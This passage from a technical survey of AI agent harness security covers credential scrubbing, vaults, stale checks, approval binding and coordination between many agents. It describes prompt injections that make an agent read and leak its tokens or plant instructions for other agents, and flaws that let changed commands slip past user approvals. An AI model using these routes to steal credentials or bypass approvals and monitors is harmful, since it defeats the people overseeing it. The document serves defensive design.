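A secret can also return to the environment after the harness has removed it. By default, Codex lets the model request a login shell, which runs the user's profile scripts before the command. Those scripts often set credentials, so an administrator who relies on scrubbing should disable login shells.

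On Linux, a child process can often read the environment of other processes that belong to the same user, including the harness. Claude Code's scrubbing switch therefore also runs shell commands in a separate process namespace, where they can't see processes outside it. Commands can't list or stop those processes either, so an agent can't shut down a server that the developer started in another window. Anthropic describes this isolation only for shell commands on Linux. The switch also removes the variables from the environments of hooks and tool servers, but they may still be able to read them from the harness.

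Any program on a rented cloud machine can usually request temporary credentials from a metadata service at a local network address. Scrubbing does not prevent this, so the sandbox has to block the address. Codex can do this with its network proxy, which refuses private destinations unless the user permits them. But OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that commands can connect to anything if the user enables network access without the proxy.

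Sometimes the harness exposes a secret directly, whatever the child's environment contains. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, had a flaw of this kind in its serialisation, which converts objects to text so they can be stored or sent and rebuilt later. LangChain marks its own objects in that text with a reserved label. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), it didn't neutralise the label when it appeared in ordinary data, so it could treat an attacker's data as one of its own objects.

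One type of LangChain object stands for a secret, and LangChain filled in the secret's value from the environment when it rebuilt the object from stored text. Cyata, the security company that found the flaw, notes that this lookup was on by default until the fix. An attacker didn't need direct access to the stored text. According to Strobes' *CVE-2025-68664*, the most common route is a prompt injection that controls extra fields in the model's response, which LangChain then serialises and rebuilds while streaming the answer.

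OSV published the flaw on 23 December 2025 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fixed it, and LangChain also turned off the lookup by default. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) describes a matching flaw in the framework's JavaScript version.

### When scrubbing switches off a protection

Removing too much usually causes a visible failure. Vaughan describes tools that stopped working in Codex because the name filter removed a token they needed. Users saw only an authentication error, with no sign that Codex had removed the token. Users who run into this may turn off the whole filter to get one tool working.

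A missing variable is worse when it controls a protection and the work succeeds without it. The proxy address in the table is one case. Logging is another, because an environment variable can enable Claude Code's telemetry. If orchestration code starts each Claude Code worker in a fresh environment without that variable, the workers complete their tasks but the security team receives no record of what they did. A hook that sends each command to an audit service could lose its cloud credential in the same way. If the harness lets commands proceed when a hook fails, they run without an audit.

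A fault in Codex shows how hard such a removal can be to trace, although it affected speed and not security. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch found that Codex deleted the variables that tell programs where to find shared code libraries. This is a common precaution because attackers can use these variables to make a program load hostile code. But Codex deleted them without warning, before its main code and most of its logging had started. Users saw the correct value in their own shell and an empty one inside Codex. Some programs fell back to much slower libraries, and some company libraries failed to load at all. Fitch reports that the eventual fix removed this step from the command-line program but kept it in a separate proxy for model calls, where it was more appropriate.

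OpenAI had met a related problem when it first wrote the environment policy. When the developer cleared all the variables and then added the permitted ones, programs in the tests of Codex's Linux sandbox began to fail in ways the developer couldn't explain, so the developer changed the variables one at a time instead. The sandbox's tests exposed this problem. A test that starts a child process and checks that its requests still reach the proxy and the log would catch the silent failures too.

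It is safer if protections don't depend on the child's environment. If the network blocks every connection that doesn't go through the proxy, a child without the proxy address gets an error instead of making an unlogged connection. An administrator can put the telemetry variable in Claude Code's managed settings file. Claude Code reads that file directly, so the setting applies however orchestration code launches the worker.

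### Keeping credentials out of reach

Scrubbing tries to remove secrets that are already close to the agent's commands. The alternative is to run those commands somewhere that never held the secrets.

Anthropic changed to this design in Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. At first, each session ran in one container, which held the harness, the session log, the credentials and the code the model wrote. To steal the tokens, an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got the model to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic considered giving the tokens narrower rights, but judged that this relied on guesses about what a model couldn't do with a limited token, and models keep improving.

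The harness now runs outside the container, and credentials follow one of two routes:

- For Git, the service uses a project's access token to copy the project into the sandbox during set-up, and attaches the token to the connection that Git uses afterwards. The agent can send and fetch changes without handling the token.
- For other tools, a vault outside the sandbox stores the tokens. The agent's call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy gets the real credential from the vault, calls the outside service and returns the result. Even the harness never sees the credential.

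The vault's guarantee is clearer than the Git connection's. Git commonly stores a connection's address in a plain file inside the project, and if the address includes the token, a command in the sandbox can read the token. Anthropic states that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, but doesn't explain how the Git connection meets that condition.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, separates the harness from compute, the sandbox where the model's commands run. The model key can stay with the harness, so a command that prints its whole environment doesn't reveal it. Commands can still expose any credentials the developer passes into the sandbox, such as those the project's tests need to reach a database.

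A harness can also insert credentials into requests without a separate vault. Strands Agents, another toolkit, has a shell that lets the developer link a credential to a URL prefix and adds the credential to matching requests. If a server redirects the request, the shell doesn't add the credential again, so an attacker can't collect it by redirecting the agent to another site. This is a weaker separation than a vault because the process that runs the shell still holds the secret.

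OpenAI was adding a similar feature to Codex in October 2026. Navigara, a site that tracks software changes, lists an update in which Codex masks credentials and a proxy inserts the real ones. If the user's shell doesn't support masking, Codex issues a warning and runs the command with the credentials unmasked. That keeps the agent working, but the warning may go unseen in an unattended run. The update also tests modes that remove the unmasked credentials or refuse to continue, which would suit unattended runs better.

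These designs stop an attacker from copying a credential and using it elsewhere, after the session has ended or outside the harness's permission checks, but they don't prevent its misuse during the session. An agent that follows a prompt injection can still send a request to delete a record through the proxy, which will supply a valid credential. The harness therefore still needs its permission checks, and each credential in the vault still needs a narrow set of rights.

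The proxy and vault also have drawbacks. Someone has to run them, and an outage stops every agent that needs an outside service. They hold many users' credentials in one place, so they join the trusted computing base and become an attractive target. Many command-line tools read credentials from the environment or a file and need changes to work through a proxy.

Separating the harness from the sandbox adds work for developers, because commands and files have to cross a boundary. But in Managed Agents, moving the harness meant that sessions no longer had to wait for a container before the first model call, and the median time to the first word of a response fell by about 60%. That figure doesn't measure the speed of tool calls through the proxy.

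Scrubbing is much easier to set up, since it can be a single setting on a developer's laptop. It is also hard to replace there, because the agent works in the developer's own account, alongside their files and saved logins. As a compromise for its own staff, OpenAI (2026) stores Codex's credentials in the operating system's keyring instead of the default plain file, and restricts which sites Codex can contact. A hosted service has less reason to rely on scrubbing, because its operator can leave the credentials out of each sandbox from the start.

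## Checks that go stale before the agent acts

An agent waits for a model call, and sometimes for a person's approval, between checking something and acting on it, so its checks have far more time to go stale than an ordinary program's.

### How likely a change is

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) measured an average of 1.7 seconds between two dependent tool calls in a simulated Slack workspace. For agents that operate a web browser, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single step of model reasoning at 5 to 15 seconds. Approval by a person takes longer, because that person may be in a meeting or asleep.

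A simple model gives an idea of the risk. Let λ be the average rate at which the checked item changes, and d the time between check and use. If changes arrive at random (a Poisson process), the probability of no change in the gap is exp(−λd), so

P(change before use) = 1 − exp(−λd).

If a record changes once every ten minutes on average and the gap is 30 seconds, λd is 0.05 and P is about 4.9%. Over 100 independent actions, the probability that a change occurs during at least one gap is 1 − exp(−100 × 0.05), or about 99%. The table shows other gaps at the same rate of change.

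| Gap between check and use | One action | At least one of 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 seconds (a browser agent that checks again just before acting) | 0.02% | 2% |
| 1.7 seconds (two tool calls in succession) | 0.3% | 25% |
| 10 seconds (one planning step in a browser) | 1.7% | 81% |
| 30 seconds | 4.9% | 99% |
| 10 minutes (a slow approval) | 63% | Almost certain |

The model assumes that λ is constant, that changes arrive independently of each other and of the agent, that the 100 gaps don't overlap, and that every change matters. Real changes often come in bursts, such as a nightly import. At the same average rate, bursts leave more gaps with no change, but a job that runs during a burst will encounter several changes. The model also covers only accidental changes, because λ doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose when to make the change.

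Long plans are riskier than the table suggests if the agent doesn't reread the record before each action. Suppose it reads everything at the start and then acts every 30 seconds. Its hundredth action relies on a reading that is 50 minutes old, and that reading alone has a 99% chance of being out of date.

Many changes, however, are harmless. If one in five affects the action, a relevant change arrives every 50 minutes on average, and the risk falls to 1% per action and 63% over 100 actions. A safeguard can therefore either shorten the gap between check and action or distinguish relevant changes from harmless ones.

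### Stale checks in everyday tasks

Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, to find out how many ordinary tasks contain such a gap. They started from AgentDojo, a test suite in which an agent handles banking, Slack messages, travel and office work through simulated tools. They kept 66 of its 97 tasks, removing those about prompt injection and those with only one tool call, since a stale check requires at least two calls.

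They labelled these tasks by hand, using the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo supplies for each. They counted a task as vulnerable if an earlier call read something that could change and a later call relied on it being unchanged, such as checking a calendar and then booking a meeting in a free slot. By this test, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. The label describes the structure of a task and doesn't show that a change is likely or that anyone could benefit from it.

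Lilienthal and Hong then tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model.

In prompt rewriting, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools before the agent plans, then rewords the request so that the agent avoids risky sequences or confirms the state immediately before acting. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, though it made no safe plan vulnerable. The original requests were quite explicit, which probably left the planner little choice of tools.

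State integrity monitoring looks for risky sequences of tool calls as the agent works. Beforehand, GPT-4o examines every ordered pair of tools and labels those in which the second call could rely on something the first call checked. The monitor stores these labels as a finite state automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. If the next call would complete a labelled pair, the monitor halts it and alerts the user. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences supplied by AgentDojo and 14% of those the agent planned itself. Its AUC, a measure of how well it separated vulnerable sequences from safe ones, was 0.62 on the supplied sequences and 0.57 on the agent's own, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4o based its labels on tool descriptions alone, whereas the people labelling by hand also considered the user's request.

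Tool fusing combines a labelled pair of tools into one, so the agent doesn't stop to reason between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Some gap remains unless the fused tool also locks the resource. Fusing also runs the second step before the model can check the first result, so it suits pairs where ordinary code can make the decision. The tool fuser takes its pairs from the monitor, so it doesn't fuse vulnerable pairs that the monitor fails to label.

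With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three runs on 66 tasks. Both percentages are surprisingly low, given that hand-labelling had found 55 of the 66 original plans vulnerable, or 83%. This test probably relied on the monitor to detect vulnerabilities. A monitor that catches 14% of 55 vulnerable plans would report about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, most of the vulnerable runs went uncounted both before and after the defences were added. The shorter gap is the more convincing result, and it held in the combined test, where the average fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

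### Web pages that change while the agent plans

Jiang and colleagues studied the gap inside a single step of a browser agent. The agent takes a snapshot of the page, its model chooses an action, and the agent applies that action to the live page. Let s_c be the state of the page at the check and s_u its state at the use. Bind(a, s) is the button, link or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. A stale check occurs when

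s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load over the spot where the agent is about to click, so the click opens the advertisement.

The tests covered ten popular open-source agents on nine pages built for the study and five real websites. In some cases the interface changed, as when a pop-up covered the target or a rotating banner moved on. In others the data changed. One task was to buy a plane ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. In the rest, one-time passwords or CAPTCHAs expired before the agent could submit them.

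All ten agents failed every data and expiry case, and seven also failed every interface case. The three exceptions were Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, which refer to a button by its identity in the page's code. The other seven click on screen coordinates. If a button disappears, an agent that uses the page's code usually gets an error, while one that uses coordinates clicks on whatever is now at that spot.

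Some of these failures are mild. Two of the real-website cases involve a share price and a Bitcoin price that update every few seconds, and a slightly old figure counts as a failure. If a password expires, the agent can try again, although an agent that is always too slow may keep retrying indefinitely. The ticket purchase is more serious because the agent spends the user's money in violation of an explicit limit.

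Jiang and colleagues propose a defence that uses two standard browser functions to record changes to the page's content and the size of its elements while the model plans. Just before acting, the agent checks this record and cancels the action if anything has changed. They added the defence to OpenAI's sample browser agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced a failure without the defence, and none did with it. Adding a warning about page changes to the system prompt made no measurable difference.

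A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both in one indivisible operation. An attacker who knows that planning takes between 10 and 15 seconds could try to time a page change to fall within that gap. If every planning time in that range is equally likely, the best guess succeeds with probability 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In practice, a change at a fixed time succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts and a change at a random time in 3 of 1,000. These rates are low for a single visit, but a popular website could try this on every agent that visits.

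The drop to zero reflects mistakes avoided and doesn't measure how many tasks the agent completed. The monitor ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but an advertisement refreshing elsewhere on the page can still make it cancel a harmless click. If prices on a page change every few seconds, an agent that takes ten seconds to plan might never get to act.

### Why checking again isn't enough

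A simple remedy is to make the agent recheck everything just before it acts. Zheng and colleagues compared this with commit guards, conditions that the system checks in the same operation that makes the change. They used sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file or granting a role. For each, they prepared changes that made the pending action unsafe and matching changes that left it safe. They ran the tests in a simulator and on PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

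They compared three guards. A global epoch guard blocks the action if a system-wide change counter has moved. A version guard blocks it if the record the agent read has a new version number. A predicate guard tests the facts that make the action safe, for example that a job's status is still "failed", and ignores version numbers. The table gives the results of the scripted database tests, in which a second program made its change at the worst possible moment.

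| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that caused a block | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check again, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global epoch guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Checking again gave no protection here because the change landed between the second check and the write. But when other programs made their changes at random times, checking again let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, compared with as many as 66% under the heaviest conditions without any check. A second check is therefore a good defence against accidental changes, but an attacker who can time a change to land in the short gap before the write can still get past it.

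The global epoch and version guards were safe partly because they stopped so much work. Both completed fewer actions safely than no guard. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so these completion rates don't predict those of a real system. How often a version guard blocks work needlessly depends heavily on that mix. In a test with sixteen programs writing at once, needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of all attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. Each needless block also forces the agent to read and plan again, which opens a new gap between reading and acting.

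A version guard should get its version number from the software around the model rather than from the model's proposal. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models. When the guard used the number in the proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. In 43.7% of its proposals, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been given, and sometimes that number happened to match the record's new version. There were no unsafe writes when the software supplied the number it had recorded at the time of the read.

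### Deciding which changes matter

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, use a refund to explain the difference. An agent proposes to refund £80 while its limit is £100, then waits for approval. During the wait, the customer might change their display name, a manager might cut the limit to £90 or £50, or a second worker might pay the refund first. Each change gives some record a new version, but only the £50 limit and the duplicate refund make the proposed action wrong.

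ATR stores the conditions that justify a pending action. For a refund, the order must have arrived, the item must be defective and not yet refunded, the amount must be within the limit, and the agent must have authority to issue refunds. When data changes, ATR tests the conditions that depend on it. In 210,000 controlled runs, a simpler system that replanned after every version change discarded all 84,000 plans that were still valid. ATR kept them all, and neither system released an invalid action. The runs repeat 15 cases for which the developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so they show that the mechanism works if someone has listed the right conditions.

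The main weakness of this approach is that the list can be incomplete. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their written conditions didn't cover, and the predicate guard let all five through. In one, the guard let an agent delete a file just after another job had started to depend on it, because the guard checked only the file's own record. The version guard blocked three of the five, because those three happened to change the record's version. Lyu and colleagues removed the link between a critical fact and the action in 10% of unsafe cases, and ATR wrongly allowed 9.97% of them.

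Facts stored in different places are also harder to guard. In a test by Lyu and colleagues, the refund limit was in a separate policy record. A guard that checked only the order's version allowed all 100 refunds after the limit had changed. Adding the policy's version to the check blocked all 100. For the deleted file, Zheng and colleagues found that an extra condition on the table of dependencies still failed if the other job was adding its entry at the same moment. Requiring both programs to take the same lock first fixed the problem and added about 0.2 milliseconds to a deletion. Two separate companies' systems can't normally share a lock, so a harness that depends on both may have to accept some risk or refuse irreversible actions.

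A predicate guard makes sense for routine operations with well-understood conditions. For rare and irreversible operations, such as deleting data, it is reasonable to add a version guard, because a needless block does little harm compared with the damage that could result if the predicate omits a condition.

The message an agent gets after a guard blocks its action also affects whether it tries that action again. When Zheng and colleagues told models only that the version had changed, and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. This fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value, but the guard still has to test every retry.

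### Approvals that outlast the approved action

A person's approval is also a check, and it can go stale in the same way. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found one design fault behind stale readings, permissions that outlive their purpose and old tool approvals. The system treats authorisation as "checked once and trusted forever". Papers on stale checks and papers on tool servers rarely refer to each other, although checking again just before use could help with both problems.

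Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a flaw of this kind. It asked the user to approve each tool server that a project defined, but stored the approval under the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that if someone later changed the command behind that name, Cursor ran the new command without asking. Anyone who could edit the shared project could exploit this, and months could pass between check and use.

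MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected and rates the severity 7.2 out of 10. Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. Any change to the configuration, even an extra space, now triggers the approval prompt again. MITRE classifies the flaw as command injection, so a search of its catalogue for stale checks would miss it.

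Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 patched flaws in which an approval didn't cover what the agent product then did. In five, including Cursor's, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered the action. For example, one product displayed a command without some of its arguments, then ran the whole command. Thirteen of the 17 flaws come from one product, OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common either problem is.

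The same study tested the approval step in LangChain. The framework pauses before a tool call and runs it once a person approves, without rereading the affected record. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts during the pause, and all 28 writes went ahead although the approvals no longer applied. The model couldn't have detected the change, because it doesn't run between the approval and the write. An added guard blocked all 28 writes in matching runs.

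### Binding an approval to its content

A harness can prevent substitutions like the one in Cursor by tying each approval to a hash of the exact action. It writes the action in a standard form, shows it to the user and stores its hash with the approval. Before running the action, it computes the hash again and refuses if the two hashes differ.

An approval can be tied to the exact action approved, an idea that *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) traces to European payment rules. Under those rules, the authentication code for an online payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code. Of eight agent products whose approvals Kodathala and colleagues could test for this, four allowed the action to change after approval.

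In their own design, a gateway outside the agent's reach converts each tool call into a description Δ and computes

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)),

where JCS is a standard way of writing structured data, so that the same data always gives the same text. The user's phone signs a message that commits to h. The gateway then runs the copy of the call that it stored, so the agent has no opportunity to submit a different one. Each approval expires and works only once.

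The hash helps only if the user saw what it covers. If the agent writes the approval prompt, it can describe an email accurately but leave out a hidden recipient. The gateway therefore generates the prompt from the call. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks without the generated prompt and 98% with it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. No people took part, so the effect on human approvers is unknown.

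In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) bind an approval to a record of the action, the version of the policy in force and the steps the workflow actually took. If a reviewer edits a document before approving it, the record holds separate hashes for the original, the edit and the result. A small program checks the record and then carries out the action. They tested the scheme by replaying 271,035 recorded cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, so its performance in a live system is still unknown.

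That program must be the only one with the credential for the action. Otherwise, Bindschaedler and colleagues warn, an agent whose shell commands can reach the user's credentials could bypass the check. The credential vaults described earlier would prevent this.

A hash detects changes only in the data it covers. Codex's hash of a hook's definition doesn't include the script that the definition calls. A harness can hash the script too, but the script may load other files. For code, it may be simpler to copy everything at the time of approval and run the copy. A hash can also be too strict. Cursor prompts the user after a change as small as an extra space, much as a version guard can block an action needlessly. Converting the data to a standard form like JCS before hashing avoids this particular case because it removes spacing between fields.

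An action can also become wrong without changing. An £80 refund to a customer has the same hash even after another worker has paid it. The harness therefore needs to store the conditions for the refund along with the hash, and the database has to test them as part of the write.

For systems where a separate service handles approvals, Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service issue a single-use reservation for the exact action, which the database uses up as it makes the change. A reservation can remain valid for a short time after someone withdraws the approval, so it should expire quickly. But if it expires too soon, it blocks legitimate work. In a test with sixteen workers in one process, the typical delay before using a reservation was 342 milliseconds, and almost none of the reservations with a 100-millisecond limit succeeded. Giving each worker its own process cut the delay to about 21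 milliseconds, and over 95% of the reservations then succeeded when the workers were changing different records.

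## Several agents changing the same state

When several agents work on one repository or database, each time one of them writes, what the others have already read may be out of date. Sometimes one agent's work is lost, and sometimes all the work survives but doesn't fit together.

### How agents undo each other's work

A lost update occurs when two agents read the same version of some data, change their own copies and write them back, so that the later write erases the earlier one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two coding agents that open the same file. One speeds up a function while the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the file. Whichever agent saves last overwrites the other's change with the old code, and neither gets an error.

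A duplicate task claim happens when two idle workers read a task list, see that the same task is free, and both mark it as theirs. If the task is to write a test, the user pays for the work twice, and if it is to issue a refund, the customer may receive two refunds.

Changes can also merge cleanly but conflict in meaning. Git compares text, so it reports a conflict only if two agents changed the same or neighbouring lines. In another example from Yang and colleagues, one agent writes code that calls a function while a second agent renames that function in a different file. Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the program breaks. A test would probably catch this, but it might not catch what Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, calls split-brain design. Lin describes large groups of agents at Cursor in which two planning agents, unaware of each other,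 built the same concept in different ways.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, measured a conflict that involved no merge, on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. A faulty update had left three services running a bad image (the packaged program that a container runs), and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later receive a little real traffic. A listed the services before the canary existed, and B copied the service's image before A had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image.

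If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the good image. Database engineers call a concurrent run serialisable if running the participants one at a time, in some order, could have produced the same result. The canary run was not serialisable. The two agents never wrote to the same object, so telling agents to stay out of each other's files would not have helped.

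### A shared budget with and without version numbers

Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of $100. Agent A's purchase costs $60 and agent B's costs $50, so the budget covers either purchase but not both. In the right-hand column of the table, the ledger keeps a version number and accepts a write only if it includes the current number.

| Step | Plain ledger | Ledger with version numbers |
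|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads $100 | A reads $100, version 7 |
| 2 | B reads $100 | B reads $100, version 7 |
| 3 | A spends $60 and writes $40 | A asks to write $40 over version 7; the ledger accepts and moves to version 8; A spends $60 |
| 4 | B spends $50 and writes $50 | B asks to write $50 over version 7; the ledger refuses |
| 5 | | B reads $40, version 8, and drops the purchase |
| Result | $110 spent, ledger shows $50 | $60 spent, ledger shows $40 |

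With the plain ledger, the agents overspend by $10, but the ledger shows $50 left. It would show the same balance if B had been the only buyer, so an auditor who checked only the ledger would find nothing wrong.

As with the version guards described earlier, the ledger has to check the version and write the balance in one indivisible step. The agent also has to wait for the ledger to accept the write before it spends anything. If B paid first and recorded the payment afterwards, the refusal would keep a conflicting write out of the ledger, but the money would already be spent.

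The agents could instead send the ledger an operation, such as "subtract $50 if at least $50 remains". Like a predicate guard, this avoids needless refusals. But if a harness retries after a crash, it can charge the budget twice, whereas writing "$40" a second time changes nothing.

### What coordination costs when a model is slow

Databases have prevented such faults for decades, but their methods assume work that takes milliseconds, not the minutes that an agent may spend thinking.

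A lock lets only one agent at a time use a resource. It prevents lost updates if the agent takes the lock before reading and holds it until after writing. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested locks with four agents that tried to cancel or modify the same shop orders. Locks that covered only one tool call at a time barely reduced conflicts, from 4.97 per run to 4.91, because each agent released its lock while it planned. Locking the whole workflow prevented every conflict, but agents then waited for each other even when they were working on different orders.

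If an agent holds a lock while it plans for five minutes, the agents that need the lock are blocked for at least five minutes. Agents can also deadlock, where each holds a lock that the other needs. This is common because agents tend to read widely before they act. Across ten scenarios that Lyu, Zhang and colleagues designed to produce conflicts, pairs of agents deadlocked 0.81 times per run on average, and locking was only 4% faster than running the agents one after the other. A program that doesn't check the lock can still change the state. If an agent crashes while holding a lock, the others wait until it expires, but a short expiry time can release the lock while a slow agent is still working.

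A transaction groups several reads and writes so that either all of them take effect or none do. When a worker merges two customer records, for example, a transaction prevents the database from deleting one record without updating the other. Transactions don't always prevent lost updates, because databases offer several levels of isolation between them. At PostgreSQL's default level, both purchasing agents could read $100 inside a transaction and then commit their own balances. A stricter level would make the second transaction fail.

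A transaction that stays open during a model call may hold locks for minutes, or fail after the model has finished its work. Developers can avoid this by having ordinary code run a short transaction after the model call ends. The agent's original read happens outside that transaction, so the code still has to check a version number or a condition before writing. Rolling back a database transaction also can't undo a sent email or a payment made through another company.

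Compare-and-swap writes a new value only if the current one is what the writer expects. The ledger's version check is an example. Comparing versions is safer than comparing balances, because a balance can drop from $100 to $40 and return to $100 after a refund, and comparing balances would miss both changes. No agent has to wait, but an agent whose write fails may have to repeat minutes of work.

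Optimistic concurrency control extends this check to everything a transaction has read, and restarts the transaction if any of that data has changed. In tests by Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, this method was slower than running the agents one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens. In the canary scenario, B had begun by listing the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict. B discarded about 32 seconds of work, although only one field in it was wrong.

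The waste grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose n agents read the same version, take equally long, and start again after each refusal. One succeeds in each round, so the total number of attempts is

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2.

In the worst case, where all eight agents work on the same record, they would need 36 attempts to make eight changes. Agents that work on different records don't collide. However, a check on one record misses changes in others, as in the earlier refund tests.

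Separate branches give each agent its own copy of the project, which it merges into the main version when it finishes. Agents can't overwrite each other's unfinished work, and they can take as long as they need. Someone has to resolve any conflicts when the branches are merged, and a branch that has been open for hours will probably have more of them. Yang and colleagues cite tests of a coding system called CAID in which agents with separate working copies scored 63.3%. Agents sharing one copy scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.2% for a single agent.

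When agents work on separate branches, conflicts in meaning go unnoticed unless a test or reviewer finds them after the merge. Review is hard for a model, according to Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, because it has to work out what each agent intended from the merged code alone. Branches also work only for state that the harness can copy, and a live cluster or production database usually has no second copy in which an agent can try its changes.

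In a single-writer queue, agents send their changes to one process, which applies them in order. Two writes can't overlap, and an agent can keep working after submitting a change. But the writer has to be fast. At the peak of a project to build a web browser, Cursor's agents made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, which would leave a single writer 3.6 seconds for each. Ordinary code might manage that, but a model that spent two minutes reviewing each change would get through only 30 an hour. Lin reports that Cursor's newer system peaks at around 1,000 commits a second. Cursor built its own version control system for it, partly because Git's coarse locks don't suit hundreds of agents.

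A queue also can't correct a request based on an old reading. If both purchasing agents send the queue their final balances, the ledger still ends at $50. They need to send either a conditional subtraction or a version number that the writer can check.

Real products often apply these methods to only part of the shared state. In Claude Code's agent teams, a lead agent shares a task list with several teammates, each a separate Claude Code session. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, explains that the harness locks a file when a teammate claims a task, so two teammates can't claim the same task. The lock doesn't cover the project's own files, so two teammates editing the same file can overwrite each other's changes. Osmani advises giving each teammate its own set of files, but this depends on the models following the instruction. The task list can also be wrong without a race, because teammates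 sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.

### A thousand agents working on one proof

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a much larger test of coordination by Anthropic, in which a team of 1,000 agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They started with a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and 47 smaller results from a proof that Anthropic had published in September 2026.

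The September project used dozens of agents, took 11 days and had a researcher directing the work. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. Anthropic solved this with Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement depends on smaller ones and which of them are ready for an agent to prove. It also keeps every statement in its own file, so agents rarely need to edit the same one. For the 1,000-agent run, Anthropic replaced Prove2Me with general-purpose tools:

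- Each agent had a sandbox on its own lightweight virtual machine, with no internet access.
- Each agent worked on its own Git branch and submitted finished proofs to the main branch through merge requests. A grader checked the proofs there.
- All the agents shared a Postgres database, in which they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Anthropic chose it partly because its transactions can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents.
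- A gateway outside the sandboxes was their only connection to anything else. It called the model and passed on Git and database requests.

The separate machines solved a more basic problem, a shortage of computing resources. When Anthropic ran the agents on one shared machine, the machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Locks and version numbers would not have prevented this, since the agents were competing for the machine's resources.

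The run shows that a large team can organise itself with standard tools. Anthropic gave it one lead and 999 helpers, told the lead to divide up the work, and offered no other guidance on organisation. Branches kept unfinished proofs apart, and every agent could see in the database who was doing what. The team used a third as many output tokens as the September project and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But these reductions can't be attributed to the coordination alone, because the team also had a newer model and the 47 proved results.

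Mathematics in Lean is an unusually favourable case for agents sharing state. If two agents' work doesn't fit together, the proof fails to compile. Most software projects have only tests, which can pass even when two changes don't work together. A proved statement also stays true while other agents work, whereas an account balance or the software image a service runs can change.

The run is much weaker evidence about security. The failures on the shared machine came from a shortage of resources, so moving the agents to separate machines didn't test how well those machines would contain a hostile one. Anthropic also used a classifier to check every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor to review the agents' actions afterwards. A finished proof doesn't show whether those controls worked either, because Lean accepts a valid proof however the agents produced it.

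The shared database could even spread an attack. A transaction stops two agents from claiming the same task, but it doesn't stop an agent from storing a false or malicious note. If one agent followed a prompt injection, it could leave instructions in the database for the other 999 to read, and the gateway would pass them on as ordinary database requests. These agents were unlikely to read text from strangers because they had no internet access, but a team of agents that reads customers' emails would do so all the time.

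### When another agent's write splits a permission check

The state that agents share often includes permissions. One agent may check whether an account is active or a limit still applies while another is changing the account's status or the limit.

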